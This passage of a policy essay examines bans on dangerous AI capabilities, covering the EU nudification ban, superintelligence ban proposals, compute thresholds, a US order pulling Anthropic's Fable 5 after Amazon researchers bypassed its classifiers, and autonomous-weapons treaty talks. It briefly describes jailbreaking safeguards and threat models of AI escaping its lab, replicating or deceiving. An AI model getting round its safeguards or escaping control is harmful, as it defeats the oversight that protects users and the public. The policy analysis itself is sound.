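- the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

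A person or organisation that uses a system breaks the law only by using it for the purpose of making such material. Someone who makes holiday pictures with an image generator that has weak safeguards has not broken the law, though the company that supplied it may have.

An app that advertises undressing strangers falls under the first case. A general image generator that will do the same on request, with no safeguards to stop it, falls under the second. The same generator is legal if it has effective filters, even though its weights could be identical to those of the illegal version. The EU has therefore banned the capability when it lacks safeguards, while leaving the general model on the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says in its preamble that the ban should not prevent companies from developing the technical ability to generate or manipulate images.

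The second case also lets a regulator act without finding a victim or an incriminating email, because it can get the evidence by testing the system. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes such a test by a European watchdog in July. Seven of the nine leading image tools on Hugging Face undressed a woman in response to a plain prompt, and only 3 percent of tools had any moderation. Anyone can repeat this kind of test. Testing for child abuse material would normally be a crime, so the preamble allows for legitimate testing of whether a system complies.

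The drafters also had to separate the forbidden images from many harmless ones. The ban leaves out cartoons, nudes that do not depict an identifiable person, and edits that change only the background or brightness of an existing intimate picture. Virtual changing rooms and medical simulations are legal as long as the person consents or no intimate parts are exposed. But a photograph does not show whether the person in it has consented, so a company whose product is meant for intimate images needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

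### Who answers for a model without safeguards

Models with published weights are the hardest case, because users can remove the safeguards. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a civil-society group, supported a ban but warned against making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse by others. Köver explains that the new rules take account of this by holding anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, liable for what is in effect a new system.

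The original company's share of the blame then depends heavily on how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguard. The company should have foreseen users getting around a filter by rewording a request, but it has a much better defence if they have to retrain the model. This divides the blame sensibly, but the unguarded copies stay in circulation, and the person who made them may be anonymous.

The most obvious objection to the ban is that its articles do not define "reasonable and adequate". Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Its examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and results. The law firm Paul Weiss advises its clients to start with much the same measures. But it is unclear how much reduction is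 sufficient. A filter that stops 99 percent of attempts would still let through 10,000 images in a million. Köver notes that people can get around the blocks at OpenAI and Google too, so even the largest companies can't be certain that they comply.

The Commission responded with draft guidelines, which it published on the day the ban took effect. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, they explain how the ban works and are open for comment until 8 January 2027. Companies must therefore obey the rule before the official explanation is final, and courts may later read the law differently. The vagueness has a good reason, though, because a list of approved filters would soon be out of date, while a duty to match the state of the art becomes stricter as filters improve.

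The same wording would work less well for a more dangerous capability. Almost anyone can recognise a forbidden image, but it takes an expert, and perhaps a laboratory, to judge whether a model's instructions for altering a virus would work. A safeguard that only reduces the number of failures also makes less sense when a single failure could start an epidemic than when each failure harms one person, however badly. A government would therefore have more reason to require that a model lack such a capability altogether.

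### Three proposals to ban superintelligence

People who want to ban superintelligence have to define something that does not yet exist. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI.

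The statement does not set a compute threshold, name a test or specify who would measure the consensus. That is reasonable for a petition, which is meant to show how many people agree on the aim. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. If the statement were law, a company could argue that it did not cover its next model because the model would beat most people at most tasks, but not all people at essentially all of them.

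Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, proposed an "International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence" in June 2026. Froman calls the idea "rather draconian" and sums it up as making the latest and most advanced models illegal to build. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti wrote with several co-authors, proposed more specific prohibitions. Besides superintelligence, it would forbid AI that can break out of the environment its developers confine it to, and AI that improves other AI at machine speed. A model might show either ability well before it surpassed humans at everything, so both are easier to test for than superintelligence. However, "improves other AI" needs a narrow reading, because AI now writes much of the code at leading companies.

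The MIRI draft limits the amount of computation used in training. Its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP applies whether or not anyone thinks the model would be superintelligent, and a lower limit of 10²³ applies to post-training, so a company could not improve an existing model with an enormous second round of training. An engineer can tell whether a project is legal under this draft much more easily than under the other two proposals. But the draft also forbids models nobody considers superintelligent, including the leading ones of 2025.

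### Why a catastrophe makes a poor definition

Some proposals define the forbidden system by what it might do to humanity. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* (2025) argues that such a definition cannot work because a ban has to apply before the harm. If extinction is what makes a system illegal, nobody can prove a breach until it is too late to enforce the ban. The paper proposes that legislators instead ban the abilities that make a catastrophe possible. It lists autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception, but only as illustrations.

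She also wants strict liability, under which a company breaks the law by creating the dangerous condition, whatever it intended and even if no harm follows. Other laws already work this way. European data-protection authorities can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has stolen data, and American export law penalises companies for supplying restricted software without a licence, whatever their motive.

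Her argument is strongest against definitions that refer to the catastrophe itself. The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar is slightly different, because it covers a system that *could* plan and carry out humanity's destruction. In principle, a court could apply that definition before any catastrophe happened. But no laboratory can safely test for that ability, so the court would have to infer it from lesser abilities, and it would be better to name those in the law.

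She is less convincing when she describes the EU's AI Act as a law that applies only once a system is in use and the harm is measurable. The new ban on nudification doesn't fit that description, because a company can break it by putting a system without safeguards on sale, before anyone has misused it. But she is right that the act lets companies build forbidden systems internally. That would defeat the purpose of a ban on superintelligence, since the people who fear it think it could escape from the laboratory that built it.

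### What arms control measured

The lawyer takes nuclear arms control as her model, which she says succeeded by setting precise limits on the precursors of catastrophe. Her examples include 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry a 500-kilogram payload 300 kilometres.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to make nuclear weapons, but it contains none of these figures. International inspectors use the first two to decide how much missing material would be alarming. The missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement among exporting countries. In these cases, governments mostly used the numbers to check and carry out a ban that they had defined in ordinary words. That may be a better model for AI, because a treaty can keep a broad prohibition and leave the measurements to technical experts, who can revise them without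 countries having to ratify the treaty again.

Precise limits also encourage people to build right up to them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and the major navies then built cruisers of almost exactly that size. The lawyer expects AI companies to treat compute thresholds the same way, as multinational companies do with tax law. She warns that if people in AI safety do not define what is banned, policymakers will have to, and they will probably choose compute because it is the easiest thing to measure, after which company lawyers will find ways around the limit.

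A limit on plutonium also stays useful for longer than a limit on compute. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and later designs need somewhat less, but nobody has cut the amount a hundredfold. The compute needed for a given AI ability falls by that much within a few years.

### How compute thresholds age

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. Suppose the compute needed for some dangerous ability halves every *h* months. After *t* months, a developer needs only 1/2^(*t*/*h*) of the original amount, so a limit on training compute must fall to the same fraction of its original value to stay equally safe.

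The usual estimate of *h* comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They compared more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months. Their 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, which makes a very large difference over time:

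| Halving time | Factor after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5 | 28 | 4,096 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 8 | 181 |
| 14 months | 1.8 | 3.3 | 20 |

If the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every 8 months, the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²³ in two years to keep banning the same capability. After about four and a half years it would reach 10²², the level at which the draft's inspections begin. 16 H100 chips can do that much training in 18 days. A ban that began with a few giant data centres would then have to cover equipment that many university departments could afford, even if chips did not improve.

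More recent papers differ on how reliable the 8-month figure is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put models and tests on a common scale and found somewhat faster progress, though broadly in line with the earlier estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the past gain came from methods that help large models far more than small ones. If so, small models have improved much more slowly than the average suggests, and a low limit would become outdated more slowly than the table implies. Distillation has the opposite effect, because a small model can learn from a large one that someone has already trained. And if AI is now speeding up its own development, as Amodei said in September, estimates based on models up to 2023 or 2025 probably understate the current rate of progress.

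A government could write a falling limit into the law, but it would have to guess the value of *h* for years to come. It could instead let an agency revise the limit. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and it lets the Commission change that figure to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. MIRI proposes restricting research on algorithms so that the limit goes out of date more slowly, which means limiting what scientists may study and publish as well as what companies may train.

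The EU's threshold also has a more limited role than MIRI's. Crossing it triggers extra duties, but a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a smaller model that turns out to be unusually capable. An error in the threshold does much less harm when crossing it leads to closer examination than when crossing it makes the model illegal. For most capabilities short of superintelligence, it therefore seems better for governments to use compute to choose which models to test first, and to decide what to forbid based on the test results.

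## How to weigh the benefits a ban gives up

A government that can define a dangerous capability still has to decide whether banning it is worth what people would lose. The losses count for more politically than the gains. Hospital staff who lose a useful tool notice the same day and can point to the patients who suffer. If a ban prevents an epidemic, the people it saved never find out, and critics can say there would have been no epidemic anyway. The losses also fall on many professions at once, which is why Koonin doubts that any government could restrain AI development for long.

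Global Network Initiative's *4.3.1 “Hard” Governance in AI Deployment* finds that many governments have more often required people to use AI than restricted it. India, for example, makes online platforms use AI tools to detect and remove misinformation and deepfakes. Banning such tools later would give up more than banning them early, because the platforms would have come to rely on them. But a government that acts early has the least evidence of harm to show voters.

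### How easily the harm separates from the benefit

A ban gives up little benefit when it can remove the harmful part of a capability and leave the rest. Bans on sexual images of real people come close to this. The EU's ban on nudification depends on consent, and an image generator that blocks nonconsensual nude images can still do nearly everything else its customers want.

The useful and harmful uses of live face recognition are harder to separate. The same cameras and software can be used to find a kidnapped child or the organisers of a protest, with only a different list of faces. The system also has to scan everyone who walks past to find one person. If it scans 100,000 people a day and wrongly matches one in 10,000, it will flag 10 innocent people a day, even if the wanted person never appears.

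The abilities needed to fix software flaws and to exploit them are almost the same. A defender has to find a flaw before fixing it, and often writes a working attack to prove that it is serious. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that these companies expected AI developers to keep building models that can both carry out such attacks and defend against them. Who gets the ability first and what they do with it matter most here.

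The abilities needed to design helpful and harmful biological molecules are just as hard to separate, at least inside the model. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with their company's drug-design software, which normally penalised molecules it predicted would be toxic. When they made it reward toxicity instead, it proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX and others it predicted to be more poisonous. The software could avoid poisons only because it could predict toxicity, so removing that ability would have made it worse at designing medicines.

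However, someone still has to make the molecule, so a government can leave the design software alone and instead require suppliers to screen orders for DNA or chemicals. Koonin warns that AI is weakening this check too, because it may design dangerous sequences that the screening databases do not recognise.

### A simple test

Suppose a capability has a probability *p* of causing harm worth *H* in any given year. A share *q* of that risk comes from actors the ban does not reach, such as foreign laboratories, criminals with copied weights and agencies with an exemption. The ban can then remove at most the rest, and it pays when

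(1 − *q*)*pH* > *B* + *C*,

where *B* is the benefit lost each year and *C* is the yearly cost of enforcement.

Suppose a disaster that would cost $5 trillion has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. The expected harm, *pH*, is $100 billion a year. If 70 percent of the risk comes from actors outside the ban, the ban prevents $30 billion of expected harm a year. If the ban costs $35 billion a year in lost benefits and $5 billion to enforce, its total cost of $40 billion exceeds the harm it prevents. The table shows how the result changes with *q*.

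| Share of risk outside the ban (*q*) | Expected harm avoided | Net result after costs of $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 billion | +$60 billion |
| 0.3 | $70 billion | +$30 billion |
| 0.6 | $40 billion | 0 |
| 0.7 | $30 billion | −$10 billion |
| 0.9 | $10 billion | −$30 billion |

In general, the ban breaks even when *q* = 1 − (*B* + *C*)/*pH*. A treaty restricting a capability may therefore be worthwhile even when a national ban is not. If enough countries joined to lower *q* from 0.7 to 0.3, the harm avoided would rise from $30 billion to $70 billion, although the group's total would also have to include the benefits each new member gave up.

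The probability of the harm matters as much as *q* and is harder to estimate. If it were 4 percent instead of 2, the ban would prevent $60 billion of expected harm even with *q* at 0.7, which is more than the benefits it gives up. Nobody can reliably tell 2 percent from 4 percent for an event that has never happened, so the test is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for proving either of them right.

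*B*, the benefit a ban gives up, is easy to overstate. It is only the difference in value between the banned tool and the best legal substitute, which may be small if last year's model is nearly as good. The harm a ban prevents is also easy to overstate, since an attacker who loses one model may do almost as well with another.

Some capabilities also protect people from actors outside the ban, so banning them increases the risk that remains. If that risk grows by a fraction *r*, the ban removes (1 − *q*)*pH* of expected harm but adds *rqpH*. With *q* at 0.7 and *r* at 0.2, it removes $30 billion and adds $14 billion. If *r* is above about 0.43, the ban increases total expected harm, even before counting the other benefits lost. This is a serious objection to banning AI that finds software flaws, but it doesn't apply to nudification, which protects nobody.

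### What the test leaves out

The test does not account for rights. It would let a company digitally undress strangers in photographs if enough customers enjoyed the results. A government that thinks this violates the rights of the people in the photographs does not need to know how much the customers would pay. Adding up gains and losses also hides who gains and who loses. With live face recognition, for example, the people whom the police wrongly stop may belong to a minority that gains little from the extra security.

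It also treats a 2 percent chance of losing $5 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $100 billion a year. A rich country could bear the annual loss for decades but might never recover from losing $5 trillion. If the disaster were human extinction, there would be no later years in which to make up the loss, and it is hard to choose a value for *H*.

Governments can usually lift a ban, but they cannot recall published weights or an engineered virus. This is a good reason to prefer a temporary ban while the facts are uncertain. But delay can also do irreversible harm, because patients may die waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to find.

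### How the United States took Fable 5 offline

The American order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models tested several of these questions in practice. Anthropic had introduced its first Mythos model in April. The model could find unknown software flaws and combine them into a complete attack, so the company at first gave it only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 for defensive work, and the general public received Fable 5, which had classifiers (smaller AI systems that block risky requests) to keep users from its most dangerous abilities.

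Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials on another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

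A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. The order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

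Lutnick's legal basis was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get hold of the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls using that ground against every foreigner unprecedented. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or code. The department could reply that access makes distillation possible, but the essay argues that this reply is weak under the existing rules. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

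### Why the government acted

The two sides disagree about how dangerous the bypass was. Amazon's researchers had used it to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit code. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed the researchers' report, told Axios that they had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

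Officials replied that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. One official told Axios that no other company's model was as capable as Mythos. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reported that he also said the order had not needed review by other departments.

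Trust had broken down before Amazon's discovery. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 that could use Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government systems and spies on foreign ones, was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

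If Anthropic's tests are right, the order had almost no security benefit against this particular bypass, because anyone who wanted the same help could get it from another model, including a Chinese one. That puts *q* close to 1. But the government may have feared that the bypass would open up more of Mythos's abilities. That fear would better justify a short pause for testing than an order with no end date that covered every foreigner, including allies.

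### What the order cost and how it ended

The order reached well beyond its stated purpose. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California complained that it even barred Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research, Business Recorder reported. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies that had built Fable into their own products to look for every program that might use it.

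The loss weakened the cyber defences of American allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had suddenly lost Fable. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes renewed calls across Europe for AI that Washington cannot switch off. Froman thinks foreigners now have to choose between American models they could lose at any time and domestic or open ones, largely from China. If many choose domestic or open models, the next American ban will cover less of the world's AI.

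On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, according to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

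Anthropic also trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also stops harmless requests more often during routine programming and passes them to an older model. This left users with a slightly less useful Fable instead of none, and the loss falls mostly on programmers doing legitimate work.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

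Cryptography protects bank transfers, medical records and software updates with mathematical problems that an outsider cannot solve in a reasonable time. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and which governments had already begun to adopt to protect against future quantum computers.

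The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public, but they brought forward their own switch to the new standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. Official warnings three days earlier were less clear. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA and two other federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat".

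If AI had been banned from learning to break codes, the flaws would still have been there, and defenders would not have known about them. The companies point out that other countries have AI laboratories too. Two of the companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, which suggests that a third laboratory could do the same. A ban that covered only American companies would have denied defenders the warning and left the danger in place. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), had already argued that there could be no better time for AI to get good at this work, since the world was in the middle of replacing its cryptography.

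The opposite danger is that the discovery leaks before people have replaced the old systems. Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and read them later, and switching to the new standards does not protect messages they have already copied. These risks are a strong reason to control the results. Anthropic had handled a less dangerous discovery differently in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, because neither attack affected any system in use.

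The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to create new attacks on widely used cryptography, according to oaoage's *OpenAI と Anthropic の共同声明* (2026), a Japanese summary of the statement. They still plan to test new models' ability to attack cryptography before release, so that defenders have time to prepare. This arrangement seems better than a ban for now, but it gives two companies and one government a great deal of power. A foreign bank cannot tell which of its systems to replace first, and the NSA has its own reasons to keep some flaws secret.

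### When exemptions empty a ban

An exemption restores some of the benefit but leaves more of the risk outside the ban, so it lowers *B* and raises *q*. In the earlier example, a ban with *q* at 0.7 prevented $30 billion of harm and cost $40 billion. Suppose an exemption for licensed hospitals and laboratories restores 70 percent of the benefit and raises *q* to 0.8. The ban now prevents only $20 billion of harm, but it costs only $12 billion, so it is worthwhile. If the exempt group were careless enough to raise *q* above 0.88, the ban would again cost more than the harm it prevented.

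The EU's ban on live face recognition by police is a harder case, because the exemptions apply to the same people the ban is meant to restrain. Police may still use it to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to act against a terrorist threat or an imminent danger to life. They may also use it to look for suspects in 16 kinds of crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. These include murder and terrorism, but also drug trafficking and taking part in a criminal organisation, which are common enough that police could justify using it often.

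The AI Act sets conditions on these exceptions. A member state has to pass its own law before its police can use any of them, so a state that does nothing keeps a complete ban. The police may look only for specific people and must limit each search in time and place. A judge or independent authority must approve the search. In an emergency, the police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

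These conditions could be well designed and still fail in practice. To use an exception quickly, a police force needs the cameras, software and trained staff in place already. After that, a lawful search differs from an unlawful one only in the list of faces, which outsiders cannot see. Whether the exceptions make the ban meaningless will depend on how often the police apply, how often judges refuse, and whether anyone checks the emergency searches afterwards.

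A narrow exemption for a few identifiable users does much less damage than one for a common purpose that anyone can claim. An exemption for "security research", for example, would cover nearly everyone who looks for software flaws, including some criminals.

### Staged and licensed access

A government or company can limit a capability to approved users and let in more of them over time, instead of banning it and then listing exceptions. Project Glasswing started with 12 partners whose systems controlled critical American infrastructure, then added about 40 software companies and later many foreign organisations. They were meant to find and fix flaws in their own software before criminals had a comparable model. In September 2026, OpenAI similarly limited the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts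 customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Companies run these programmes voluntarily, whereas a licence would make approval a legal requirement. The United States is in between. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release, and Koonin notes that it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. One person familiar with the Fable order called the result a "de-facto licensing regime".

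Critics of the June arrangements told Reuters that the administration's choice of "trusted" companies was unfair and opaque. An actual licensing law would at least require published criteria and allow appeals, but even a fair list would probably favour large organisations that can prove they are secure. A small hospital may need the protection more than a bank does, but it has no staff to handle the application. Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, which would also keep it from being the only company under such an order.

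Staged access also has a time limit, because open-weight models are less than a year behind and no list of approved users can restrict them. When the Fable order ended, Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit, pointed out that it was still unclear how the government would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards. A software company can often fix a flaw and send the correction to its customers before open-weight models catch up, but a few months would rarely be enough to develop, test and distribute a vaccine against a virus that nobody has yet made.

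## The attempt to ban autonomous weapons by treaty

A government can license an AI capability at home, but no army wants to give up a weapon its enemies keep. Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2013, but by November 2026 they had not agreed to negotiate one. The history of earlier weapons bans helps explain why.

### When states give up a weapon

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) examines why some weapons bans hold and others collapse. States want a ban when a weapon seems horrible and has little military value. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes needless suffering, cannot spare civilians or makes war more likely. Whether the ban then works depends on how clearly it defines what is banned, whether armies can obey it, whether states can check each other's compliance, and how many states have to join.

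Military value usually decides whether a weapons ban holds. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but the states that have them keep them because nothing else gives them as much political power. The clarity of a ban also matters a great deal. Armies have mostly obeyed total bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany both avoided bombing each other's cities. That restraint ended after German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940 and Britain bombed Berlin in return.

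Lamberth and Scharre think fear of retaliation does more than a treaty's legal status to make states comply. They cite the political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

The table applies these conditions to four earlier bans and to autonomous weapons. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Weapon | Military value | Horror | Clarity of the line | Result |
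|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low | High | Fairly clear | Ban has held since 1995 |
| Chemical weapons | Low against a protected army | High | Clear for weapons, less so for ingredients | Most states comply, a few have not |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful, because they are hard to control | High | Clear for weapons, unclear for research | One superpower cheated for years |
| Anti-personnel mines | Moderate, higher on a hostile border | High | Clear | Many states joined, some have left |
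| Autonomous weapons | High and rising | Disputed | Unclear | No treaty |

States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. The treaty covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whatever their power, so its drafters did not have to predict how the technology would develop. By contrast, the ban on poison gas that predated the First World War covered only gas released from projectiles, and Germany got around it at Ypres by releasing chlorine from canisters. In an August paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross cites the laser ban as evidence that acting early works, and wants states to do the same for autonomous weapons (ICRC 2026). But armies lost very little by giving up blinding lasers, since they kept lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs.

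The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and its members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, but Syria used chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

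The ban on anti-personnel mines has recently become a less encouraging precedent. More than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty, though the United States, Russia and China did not. Lamberth and Scharre called the ban a success in 2023. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, began to withdraw. ThePrint attributes the withdrawals to Russian threats. Mines had become more valuable to countries that feared invasion by a neighbour outside the treaty, even though they were as cruel as before.

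### Thirteen years of talks

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, including one on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and later set up a group of government experts.

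According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the group failed to agree on a substantive report in 2021 mostly because Russia, India, Cuba and a few others opposed the draft. The Belgian chair had to publish the draft as his own summary. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which allowed work on a text to begin without a decision on whether it would become law. A Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, then spent three years revising a draft (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

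Most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The prohibition would cover weapons that nobody can use lawfully, for example because a commander cannot predict or limit what they will hit. A treaty could restrict what the other weapons may target, and where and for how long they may operate. ThePrint reported that the draft discussed in Geneva required "context appropriate human judgment and control".

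A total ban would be simpler, and Lamberth and Scharre's history suggests it would hold better. But it would outlaw weapons that almost nobody objects to. Many warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, because a sailor would be too slow. Most countries with navies would refuse to join a treaty that banned these guns, so its drafters have to accept a less clear line between banned and permitted weapons.

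The most important disagreement among supporters is about weapons that target people. The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, want to ban them completely. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots criticises the draft for not addressing these weapons and worries that the discussion has shifted from human control towards mere compliance with existing law. Human Rights Watch (2026) nevertheless urged states in September to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it.

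### Who supports a treaty

The number of countries that support a treaty depends on how support is measured. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution on the subject. About 130 have at some point said they want a binding treaty. In September, 76 supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch, and 70 of those were parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Most of these figures come from campaigners, who have an interest in reporting high numbers, but there is little doubt that most governments want some kind of binding rule.

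The opponents are fewer, but they are the countries that have the technology, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The United States prefers voluntary standards, which fits its domestic policy of reviewing autonomous weapons without forbidding them. It voted for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, then against a similar one in 2025. Russia says that existing law is sufficient and that any rules must take account of states' defence interests. India has also resisted a binding treaty, and Israel joined the United States and Russia in voting against the 2025 resolution.

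In 2018 China said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development. It defined these weapons narrowly, for instance as ones that nobody could stop after launch, so the ban might not have covered anything an army wanted to build.

The supporters' interests also help to explain their position. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, for example, do not expect to win a war with superior drones, so they would give up little under a ban, and it could protect them from armies that might. This does not make their arguments wrong, but it means that the number of supporting governments is a poor measure of how much military power the treaty would cover.

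### Is the existing law of war enough?

Russia's legal argument is worth taking seriously because the law of war already requires armies to distinguish fighters from civilians, call off attacks that would harm civilians excessively, and take precautions. These duties apply whether an army uses a rifle or an autonomous weapon. Many states must also review the legality of new weapons before using them. An army that ignores these rules might also ignore a new treaty.

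According to the legal news service Jurist, most governments at the November conference replied that the law was not written for machines that choose targets. Deciding whether an attack would cause excessive harm means weighing the expected military gain against the danger to civilians, often with incomplete information. The law assumes a person makes that judgement, but does not specify how much of it a commander may leave to software. It is also unclear who should be held responsible for a wrongful killing if the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer each did roughly what their job required.

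The ban on blinding lasers supports the case for a specific rule. States wrote a protocol against these lasers in 1995, even though one could have argued that the general ban on weapons causing unnecessary suffering already covered them. After that, armies no longer had to decide for themselves whether the lasers were legal.

Some defenders of autonomous weapons argue that they could save civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine does not panic or take revenge, and need not shoot first to protect itself. In 2018 the United States gave the expert group a paper on the humanitarian benefits of such technology, including more accurate strikes and munitions that disable themselves if they miss their target. If autonomous weapons made fewer fatal mistakes than human soldiers, banning them would lead to more deaths.

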